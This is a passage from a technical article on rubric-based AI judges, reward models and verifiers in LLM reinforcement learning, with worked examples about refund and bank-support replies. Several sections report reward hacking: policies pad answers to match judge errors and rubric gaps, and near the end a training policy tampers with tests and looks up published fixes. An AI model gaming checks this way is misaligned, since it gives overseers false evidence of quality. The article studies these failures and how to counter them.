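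The table shows some HealthBench results. Agreement is an F1 score, which is high only if a judge accepts most of the criteria that the reference judges accept and few of those they reject.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score, 8B policy | Score, 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
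| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | not available |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the reference judges less often than GPT-OSS 20B did, but training with it produced a much better policy. One possible reason is that GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt. If a judge wrongly gives every rollout credit for, say, mentioning a fee, its many errors don't change how the rollouts rank. The researchers also measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, and a judge may be more or less accurate on what the policy writes later in training.

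In the earlier estimate, grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Claude used about four times as many tokens, so most of the difference comes from the price per token. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored an average of one percentage point lower with Gemma as the judge on every task than with the best judge for each test. Using Gemma achieved 95% of the available improvement and cut grading costs by 98.8% relative to the reference judges. But the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with a reference judge, so they can't say how much better an expensive judge would have been.

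Some judges made the policy worse than it was before training. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest policy's responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B had a reasonable agreement score, yet policies of all three sizes trained with it ended far below where they had started. The researchers could not explain why. The title's claim also depends on the size of the policy. On the mixed HealthBench test, 11 judges have results for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Only three raised its score above the untrained model's 0.29, while seven lowered it, most of them only slightly. Each score comes from a single run.

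### Biases and random errors

Plesner and colleagues cite a survey that lists several biases of AI judges. A judge may favor the response that comes first, a longer response, or one it wrote itself. Rewording its instructions can also change its verdict.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. A judge that always chose the first response would then give every rollout 0.5, which provides no training signal but does no harm.

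Length is harder to control because a longer response often does meet more of a rubric's criteria. In the legal and financial runs, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge, and by the end between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off. The researchers didn't determine how much of the extra text was useful.

Self-preference matters most when a policy judges its own rollouts, as in Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, which a later section covers. Qwen3 8B failed as a judge of its own rollouts, but self-preference probably doesn't explain this, because it did just as badly when it judged for the smaller models.

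A judge can also give the same response different scores on different occasions. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded the same groups of responses twice with the same judge and found that the two sets of scores could push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and a second grading lowers only the first score, to 0.4. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages of the two middle responses go from 0 to +1, although their own scores haven't changed. Huang and colleagues' method estimates this uncertainty and skips groups whose update direction is too unreliable.

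Systematic biases don't average out in this way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge known biases to study how policies find them. This makes it possible to identify when the policy begins to exploit them, which is difficult with an ordinary judge because several biases act at once.

### Policies that exploit the judge

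*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. The judge can give credit for a criterion the response doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

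| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical / science | Newly credited criteria the panel rejected, medical | Newly credited criteria the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the policy's apparent new successes were therefore judging errors. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the end. Plesner and colleagues trained their medical policies for only about 100 steps, which may have been too short to reveal this damage from cheap judges.

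The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the refund example, a judge might accept "A $15 fee applies" for a criterion that requires both the fee and the reason for it. It might decide that the customer can infer the number of months from the total, even though the reply never states that number. Or it might accept any discussion of refunds as an explanation of this company's refund policy. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but its errors were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria might help with both judges.

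Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the difference to decide when to stop training.

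### Policies that exploit the rubric

A more accurate judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves something out. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting model. The models on the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

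Judging without the rubric, the panel scored the trained policy about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The rubrics put 90% of their weight on things a response should contain and less than 9% on checking facts or avoiding faults. A policy can get more reward under such a rubric by adding every fact, disclaimer and heading that might match a criterion, and it loses little if some of them are wrong.

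Only language models judged the starting model's answers to be better, and nobody asked doctors or patients which they preferred. But AI judges often favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is more convincing. The finding also makes gains on HealthBench harder to interpret, including those Gunjal and colleagues reported. Three-quarters of the weight in its rubrics is on things a response should contain, and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model's answers to the same questions.

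Developers can revise a rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before reinforcement learning begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. The Dynalize penalties described earlier resemble negative criteria that a model writes during training. None of these methods changes the reward for an unnecessary sentence that no criterion mentions.

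### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat this as a problem of recall without precision. The usual rubric reward measures recall, meaning how much of the wanted content a response includes. Precision, as they define it, is the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, called FORK, combines the two. In its simplest form:

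reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a refund reply meets every criterion but has ten sentences, only four of which are necessary and correct. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.4, so its reward is 0.57. If the policy shortens the reply to five sentences and keeps those four, precision rises to 0.8 and the reward to 0.89. The usual rubric reward would be 1 in both cases.

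A judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to the criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split among the sentences that address it, so three sentences repeating the $125 figure get a third of a point each. The judge then sets a threshold and counts sentences below it as unnecessary. In a test on 40 responses, deleting the lowest-scoring 40% of sentences hardly reduced the share of criteria met.

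Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and used GPT-5.4 to evaluate the results. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the starting model.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 1.0 |
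| Usual rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Usual reward plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| New criteria at every step | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

A policy trained on the usual rubric reward almost always lost to the model it was trained from. Adding two criteria that required every part of a response to be necessary and correct barely helped, perhaps because a long response can fail them and still earn most of the points. The damage was smaller on science questions, where the usual reward gave a win rate of 38.6% and a version of FORK that puts more weight on recall gave 61.5%.

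The simplest alternative came close to FORK. The judge decided whether each rollout was better overall than the starting model's response, considering completeness, necessity and correctness. The resulting policy had a win rate of 65.4%, although it met fewer of the criteria. This evaluation favored the alternative, because its training reward came from the same kind of comparison that the win rate measures. With different instructions for GPT-5.4, FORK led on the medical test set (84.8% to 80.8%) and trailed slightly on HealthBench (88.6% to 89.4%). FORK seems to be the better choice when a response has to cover particular facts, but its additional steps did little more for overall quality than a direct comparison.

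### Rubrics learned from preferences

A developer with preference data can also train a model to write rubrics that explain people's choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Rubric-ARM. One 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt and writes a rubric, and another, the judge, uses the rubric to choose between two responses. Both receive a reward when the choice matches the label in the data. Training alternates between the two models because the judge can't learn much while the rubrics keep changing.

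Suppose the preferred refund reply is the curt, correct one. If the rubric lists only thanks and a worked calculation as criteria, the judge picks the friendly reply with the wrong amount, and the rubric writer gets no reward. If the rubric gives most weight to the correct amount, the judge picks the curt reply, and the rubric writer gets one point. Unlike the generative reward models described earlier, the rubric writer must set its criteria before it receives the responses.

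Rubric-ARM compares two responses at a time. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to score each response alone, which is more convenient for GRPO. Scoring responses alone is difficult for models without special training. When GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used them to compare pairs of responses, Gemini chose the preferred response 71.3% of the time on average across ten tests. When Gemini scored each response separately, that fell to 42.1%, probably in large part because many scores were tied.

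Rubric-ARROW reduces ties by using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, the response earns 0.8 of that criterion's weight, and if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it earns 0.2. Rubric-ARROW also penalizes the rubric writer for long or repetitive rubrics.

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% over other methods on tests for reward models, and Jiang and colleagues report 3.0%. Both systems also improved the policies trained with them. The preferences these systems learned from may not all be human, because Rubric-ARM's initial training drew partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues class as AI feedback.

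These systems also learn the biases in their data, such as a preference for friendliness over accuracy, but a developer can at least read the resulting criteria and change them.

### What a developer can read and correct

Suppose the refund assistant starts apologizing in every sentence. If a rubric supplied the reward, the company can see which criteria the apologetic replies met, rewrite the one responsible and train again. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, built their rubric for search queries from experts' explanations of about 100 graded examples. They can trace a low score to one of its four criteria, such as whether a rewritten query keeps the names and dates in the original question. They compared the rubric's scores with the experts' ratings before using it for training.

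If a reward model supplied the reward, the company has no list to check. Once it suspects apologies, it can test whether they raise the score, much as Sharma and colleagues tested 23 features of the answers that people preferred. It can also collect new comparisons, but correcting one habit this way may let another develop, as Baldo and colleagues found with their counseling model.

Someone has to think of every criterion in a rubric, and a company may never write down that thanking a departing customer twice sounds insincere. A reward model can learn this from the choices of annotators who never explained them, but it can also learn anything else those annotators happened to like.

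## Targets that are hard to specify, such as brand voice and helpfulness

A fuzzy target is a quality that people can recognize but cannot fully state as checks or criteria, such as a company's brand voice or general helpfulness.

### Why a bank's voice is hard to write down

Suppose a bank wants its support assistant's replies to be warm, plain and never chatty. A customer writes: "The supermarket refused my card and I had to leave my shopping. What happened?" The bank had blocked her card because a payment looked unusual, and she can unblock it by confirming that payment in the app.

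The bank's editors can tell at a glance which drafts sound like the bank, but they can't state a rule that would let someone else do the same. They discover many of their rules only when they read a draft that breaks one.

The right words also depend on the situation. "I'm sorry" suits a customer who had to abandon her groceries but sounds odd to one who asked when the branch opens. Three efficient sentences are fine for someone whose card was refused but can seem cold to someone closing a late parent's account.

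The qualities also affect one another. One sentence of sympathy makes a reply warmer, but a second can make it chatty. Cutting words to make a reply plainer may also remove its warmth. Adding separate scores for warmth and plainness misses these interactions.

Good editors disagree about brand voice. One may want a bank to apologize in every reply about a refused card, while another thinks it shouldn't apologize for a security check that worked. More practice won't settle their disagreement, because neither is making a mistake.

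Each source of reward copes with some of these problems better than others:

| Problem | Program | AI judge with a rubric | Reward model trained on the editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors can't state the quality | No help | Covers only the part they can state | Can learn it, along with anything else that predicts their choices |
| It depends on the situation | Applies the same rule everywhere, unless someone writes a rule for each prompt | Reads the customer's message and can use a different rubric for each | Works for situations like those the editors compared |
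| Its parts interact | Checks each part separately | Separate criteria miss this, but an overall rating may catch it | Learns from comparisons of whole replies |
| Editors disagree | Applies the rule the bank chose | Applies the criteria the bank chose | Favors the majority |

No reward can settle a disagreement between editors. The bank has to decide whose judgment counts, or accept replies in more than one style.

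### Sorting the target

Much of the bank's voice isn't fuzzy at all, and the bank can take those parts out before it asks editors to compare anything.

| Who scores it | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Program | At most 60 words, no exclamation marks, no banned phrases such as "reach out", and the card's correct name, Everyday Card |
| AI judge | Acknowledges what happened to the customer, gives the reason, states the next step, explains any banking term |
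| Editors | Which of two replies sounds more like the bank |

The following reply passes every check and meets every criterion:

> It's embarrassing when a shop refuses your card. We blocked your Everyday Card because a payment looked unusual. If the payment was yours, you can tap Confirm in the app to unblock the card, then go back for your shopping.

It still sounds wrong. The customer never said she was embarrassed, and the last sentence seems to give her permission to go shopping. The editors would prefer this:

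> I'm sorry you had to leave your shopping behind. We blocked your Everyday Card because a payment looked unusual. If the payment was yours, tap Confirm in the app and the card will work again.

Both replies get full marks from the program and the judge, so training on those scores would treat them as equally good. The bank could add a criterion against telling customers how they feel, but it would need an exception for cases such as a customer who writes that she is furious, where acknowledging her anger may be right. Even then, the editors would probably soon find another bad draft that meets the revised criterion.

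Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested a similar division of labor. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model turns explicit requirements such as word limits into short programs. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. It also rates the whole response from 0 to 10 without looking at the rubric. With every part rescaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is:

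reward = (rubric score + share of programmed checks passed + α × overall rating) ÷ (2 + α)

Suppose the judge gives the first bank reply an overall rating of 6 and the second a 9. With α at 1, their rewards are 0.87 and 0.97. The whole difference comes from the overall rating, so the better reply gets the higher reward only if the judge shares the editors' taste. Weng and colleagues also lowered α steadily during training. At 0.2, the gap between the two rewards would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03, so the unwritten parts of the brand voice would count for less as training went on.

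In one experiment, researchers trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model against different rewards. IFEval tests whether responses meet checkable constraints, while WritingBench uses a language model to score writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall rating only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
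| Rubric, overall rating and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |

The Skywork reward model, trained on general preferences and given no rubric, improved writing almost as much as the full combination did. But it slightly lowered the IFEval score, which the combination raised by 12.1 points. The bank should therefore use a program to check its word limit rather than rely on a reward model to learn it from the editors' choices. However, this experiment used only one small policy, and the scores, which came from a language model, may not match the bank's preferences.

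The bank could build a rubric for the judge from its editors' explanations of graded examples, as Bansal and colleagues did with experts at Vanguard. Editors judging warmth, however, have no equivalent to the fairly clear question those experts had, which was whether the documents returned by a search answered the user's query.

### How a reward model could learn the wrong voice

Suppose the editors now compare 1,000 pairs of replies. Chatty drafts tend to have long sentences, so the reply they choose has the shorter sentences in 800 of the pairs. A reward model that had learned only to prefer short sentences would match 80% of their choices. That would look excellent, given how often annotators disagree with one another. A policy trained against it might end up writing:

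> Sorry about your shopping. We blocked your Everyday Card. A payment looked odd. Was it yours? Tap Confirm in the app. It will work again.

This passes every check and criterion as well, and it reads like a telegram.

The bank can find the shortcut by testing the reward model on the 200 pairs in which the editors chose the reply with longer sentences, all of which it gets wrong. The bank could then discard 600 of the other 800 pairs, keeping 200 of each kind, so that sentence length no longer predicts the choice. But that leaves only 400 pairs for training, and the reward model may still learn another shortcut that nobody thinks to test for.

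### What readers' votes teach about stories

Companies rarely publish data on their own voice, so much of the evidence on whether a model can learn taste comes from fiction. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt when one has clearly more votes. The story with more votes must also be the later post, so its lead can't come from having been online longer.

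In the original data, the longer story won 65% of the pairs. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 for training and 2,480 more recent ones for testing. Without this step, they had about a million training pairs, but the resulting reward model matched only about 70% of the votes in the balanced test and usually picked the longer story. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment on WebGPT, balancing the data for length left the reward model barely better than chance. Balancing helped here, which suggests that the votes reflected much besides length.

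| Model | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, trained on the votes (8B) | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted only | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted only | 58% |

After training, small models predicted Reddit users' votes on writing more accurately than the best prompted judge of early 2025, though current judges may well have caught up. The votes reflect more than the quality of the writing, since people also upvote for social reasons and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

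People had written all of these stories, but a reward model used in training has to score text written by a language model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then picked the stories their scalar reward model ranked highest and lowest. Crowdworkers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reward model's ranking carries some information, but 57% is a weak result for a choice between the best and worst of 64 stories.

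Baldo and colleagues used this same reward model in the training run that ended with almost every story containing the word "galactic". A reward model can evidently match 78% of readers' choices and still be unsafe to optimize for long. In their counseling run without penalties, the benchmark's score for communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52 out of 6 between the best checkpoint and the last part of training, while the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

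Reward models that haven't learned from the relevant readers do much worse. *LitBench* trained its own reward models, but *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested existing ones on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The set excluded texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining pairs differed mostly in originality, style and emotional effect. On average, four scalar reward models agreed with trained annotators on 52.7% of pairs, and 14 prompted judges agreed on 53.9%. Two of the scalar models have nearly identical results in every English genre, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average by less than a percentage point.

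One generative reward model reached 81.8% in English, which the paper attributes to reasoning before the verdict. But the other two generative models scored between 50% and 63%, and in *LitBench*, reasoning first lowered accuracy. It is still unclear whether written reasoning helps a model judge style.

The Skywork model succeeded on WritingBench despite the near-chance results, probably because a small policy's writing has plenty of ordinary faults that a general reward model can recognize, while the pairs in *Beyond Correctness* had few. A downloaded reward model might therefore help the bank get from bad replies to decent ones, but the bank would probably need its editors' choices to reach its own voice.

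### Asking the editors for reasons

Editors can also write down why they chose a reply. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used a language model to turn such comments, taken from the written feedback in HelpSteer3, into yes-or-no principles. If an editor wrote, "The next step is clear, but the reply tells her how she feels," the model would extract "clarity of next step: yes" and "avoids assuming feelings: no", and quote the words that support each one. When three volunteers checked a sample, the majority agreed with the extracted principle and its answer 88.9% of the time.

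They then kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had mentioned something similar about the same response. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, of which the most common concerned clarity, accuracy and relevance. For the bank, such a filter would remove one editor's whims, but also any flaw that all three editors noticed and only one put into words.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, and estimates the probability that the response satisfies it. The reward is:

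reward = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

A response with a 90% chance of satisfying the principle gets a score of log 9, about 2.2, and one with a 50% chance gets 0. The scalar version generates only one token, so it uses much less compute than a reward model that writes a critique.

Wang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench, which covers chat, math, code and safety, and 76.3 on JudgeBench, against 78.5 and 68.9 for the Bradley-Terry model. But the researchers had supplied the principle that best suited each category of question. When they used accuracy as the principle throughout, the lead fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. Much of the advantage thus comes from knowing which principle to supply, which the bank's editors find difficult.

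They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy with the principles. Its score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while a policy trained against the Bradley-Terry model scored 47.5. The principle-based reward came from a generative reward model that reasons before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the reasoning.

Written reasons take editors longer than choices do, and the bank might have them for only a fifth of its pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, worked with that proportion, 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. They trained a helper model to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should contain, first from the human critiques and then on pairs that had none. The helper also checks which of those points a reward model's critique covers, omits or misstates:

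critique score = 2 × covered ÷ (2 × covered + omitted + 2 × misstated)

If a critique covers two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong, it scores 4/7, or about 0.57. The reward model receives this credit only when its verdict is also right. If all its attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, it is given the key points, but not the correct answer, and revises one attempt. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt.

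Li and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on all seven of their benchmarks, including LitBench. For the 48,000 pairs without critiques, though, the key points are a model's predictions of what a person would have written. If the bank's editors never mentioned a flaw in their comments, the helper would be unlikely to list it.

### When experts disagree under a shared rubric

More careful instructions can remove misunderstandings between editors, but some disagreements remain. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 language model replies to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists rated eight qualities from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of each score. They first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing where their ratings differed.

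The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies. Perfect agreement gives 1, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Agreement ranged from 0.087 on whether a reply makes its limits clear to 0.295 on active listening. Raters disagreed more about replies on suicide than about those on ADHD.

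Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether it would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. The third psychiatrist gave high marks for stating limits only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 96% of the cases where the first gave a 4, the third gave a 2, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

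The psychiatrists also disagreed about how the qualities were related. One psychiatrist's ratings for empathy and for stating limits were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Two of the bank's editors could likewise disagree about how "warm" and "plain" are related, even if they agreed on what each word means.

Ratings may still make a good reward when raters agree poorly. This version of the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement if one person is consistently stricter than another, even if both would rank any two replies the same way. Reward models trained on comparisons need only the ranking. The correlation also falls when all the replies are of similar quality. Jafari and colleagues didn't ask for direct comparisons, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession divides. The interviews are stronger evidence because they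 show that at least some of the differences were deliberate.

Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. In *VERA-MH* (2026), practicing clinicians judged the safety of simulated conversations using a rubric whose developers had narrowed the questions and put them in a fixed order. The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and language models agreed with them about equally well. Agreement can also vary by question among the same raters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 on how far a model had come in recognizing a problem, but 0.37 on the emotional support it gave.

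The bank's editors would likewise probably agree on whether a reply states the next step, and much less on whether it is warm. Before paying for thousands of comparisons, the bank could have all the editors judge the same 50 pairs and discuss the ones they disagree on. If they disagree about apologies, the bank can choose a policy on apologies and give it to the judge as a criterion. This works only for differences that the editors can put into words.

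### Helpfulness now and later

A customer often finds out later whether a reply helped, but no later event shows whether it fit the brand's voice. Suppose a customer asks whether she can skip this month's credit card payment. One reply says yes, tells her which button to press and wishes her a good month. Another also says yes, but adds that skipping will cost $38 in interest and raise her next payment. If she rates the replies immediately, she may prefer the cheerful one, but she will probably change her mind when the interest appears on her statement.

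A single label for helpfulness mixes such considerations together. Wang and colleagues excluded "helpfulness" from their list of principles because it is an overall judgment of the response rather than a particular quality. A reward model they trained on that judgment alone scored 71.4 on JudgeBench, compared with 76.3 for the one trained on separate principles.

Developers' published definitions of helpfulness cover more than the user's immediate reaction. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to consider a person's immediate request, their deeper goals, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to help users and not to flatter them or always agree. An annotator who spends a few minutes comparing two replies can judge whether they answer the request, but has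 to guess about the person's deeper goals and wellbeing. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the risk of relying on users' immediate ratings.

The bank could ask customers for a rating a month later, but by then the model being trained would have changed many times, and most customers wouldn't remember the reply. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. A language model simulates what might happen after the advice, such as a shopper discovering that a product lacks the feature she wanted, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing that outcome. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, this served users better than ordinary RLHF did. Simulating a month is quick, but the simulation can be wrong. If it left out the interest charge, for example, the evaluator would still prefer the cheerful reply.

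Later ratings don't help when customers want different things from the same reply. With the principle-based reward model in *RLBFF*, a developer can handle this by changing the principle, without retraining the reward model. The bank could score replies for brevity when a customer has asked for short answers, and for completeness when she has asked for detail. But Wang and colleagues didn't test whether this makes individual users happier, and the method only works for preferences that someone can state. Learning unstated preferences would take comparisons from each customer, and few will compare more than a handful of replies.

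## How current training recipes combine the three sources

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, learned from both verifiers and reward models. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used only rewards that a program can compute, such as points for correct answers. A second stage lasted 1,700 steps. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that DeepSeek added general requests, and the reward models that scored them, only for the last 400 steps because longer training against the reward models could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces.

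The preferences used to train the helpfulness reward model came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, rather than directly from people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, and DeepSeek kept about 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

In R1's training, the main score came from rules on reasoning prompts and from reward models on general prompts, so the two rarely conflicted on the same response. Many later recipes apply several rewards to one response, so how they combine them matters a great deal.

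### Adding scores

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the refund request. The verifier gives 1 for the right amount and 0 for a wrong one, the reward model's scores range from 2 to 8, and the developer adds the two scores for each reply.

| Reply | Verifier | Reward model | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, curt | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Correct, plain | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, friendly | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.5 |
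| Wrong, very friendly | 0 | 8 | 8 | +2.5 |

Training would make both correct replies less likely. With the reward model alone, the advantages would have been −3, −1, +1 and +3, so the verifier hardly matters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it comes after the addition and rescales all four advantages by the same factor.

The developer could multiply the reward model's scores by 0.1. The totals would then be 1.2, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so both correct replies would win. But *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's report on a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, points out that rewards are spread widely for some prompts and narrowly for others. If the reward model scores a wrong reply to another prompt 12 points above a correct one, the wrong reply keeps a 1.2-point advantage from the reward model after the multiplication and still wins.

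Standardizing each source within the group before adding them deals with the varying spread. The verifier's results become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reward model's become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The sums are −0.34, +0.55, −0.55 and +0.34. The two sources now have equal influence, but the very friendly wrong reply still scores higher than the curt correct one. Counting the verifier double gives +0.66, +1.55, −1.55 and −0.66, which puts both correct replies ahead. Like GRPO's own division, standardizing also amplifies noise when the reward model gives the replies nearly equal scores.

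Another option is to convert the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1 and give it a weight below 1. A wrong reply can then never score higher than a correct one, as long as the verifier is right. In *Tülu 3*, adding a reward model's score hurt math results even though a correct answer earned 10 points.

### Gates and priorities

Microsoft AI avoids adding rewards of different importance. It uses two other methods, depending on the prompt.

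One way to combine rewards is a gate, which requires a response to reach a minimum on the more important reward before the less important one applies. In *MAI-Thinking-1*, an unsafe response gets the lowest possible reward, and the system never grades how well written it is. In the refund example, a gate would give both wrong replies 0 and leave the correct ones with the reward model's scores of 2 and 4. The advantages would then be +0.5 and +2.5 for the correct replies and −1.5 for each wrong one.

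Giving 0 to responses that fail the gate works here only because the reward model's scores are positive. Rufus-Air's reward model gave even preferred HH-RLHF responses a negative average score, so with that model a response that failed the gate could have outscored good ones. The score for failing has to be lower than any score the reward model can give.

Microsoft AI's other method ranks the rewards by priority and uses the less important one only when all the rollouts for a prompt tie on the more important one. With two correct refund replies and two wrong ones, only the verifier's reward would count, and the curt and plain replies would get the same advantage. If all four replies had the right amount, the reward model would rank them. This provides a training signal from groups that would otherwise give GRPO none.

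Taken literally, though, the priority rule also applies when all four replies are wrong. Without a gate, the reward model would then reinforce the most appealing wrong answer, which could do real damage on problems too hard for the policy.

Neither method protects against a policy that cheats the verifier. While training its model on software tasks, Microsoft AI caught the policy searching the internet and the project's history for the published fix, and tampering with the tests. A response that passes the verifier this way can also earn the reward for quality.

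### One source per prompt

Developers can avoid putting different rewards on a common scale by giving each prompt a single source of reward. In its general reinforcement learning stage, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sends each rollout to the verifier or reward model for that kind of task. Each training step covers 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each. A rollout for a programming problem earns 1 point if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise, while the generative reward model can score a chat reply in the same step. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so it never compares a test result with a helpfulness score.

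The developer still has to decide how many prompts of each kind to include. With routing, the policy also gets no signal about tone from the math prompts and no reliable signal about arithmetic from the chat prompts. A reply to a customer about a refund should be polite and give the correct amount, so the developer has to hope that what the policy learns from one kind of prompt carries over to the other.

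### Training in stages

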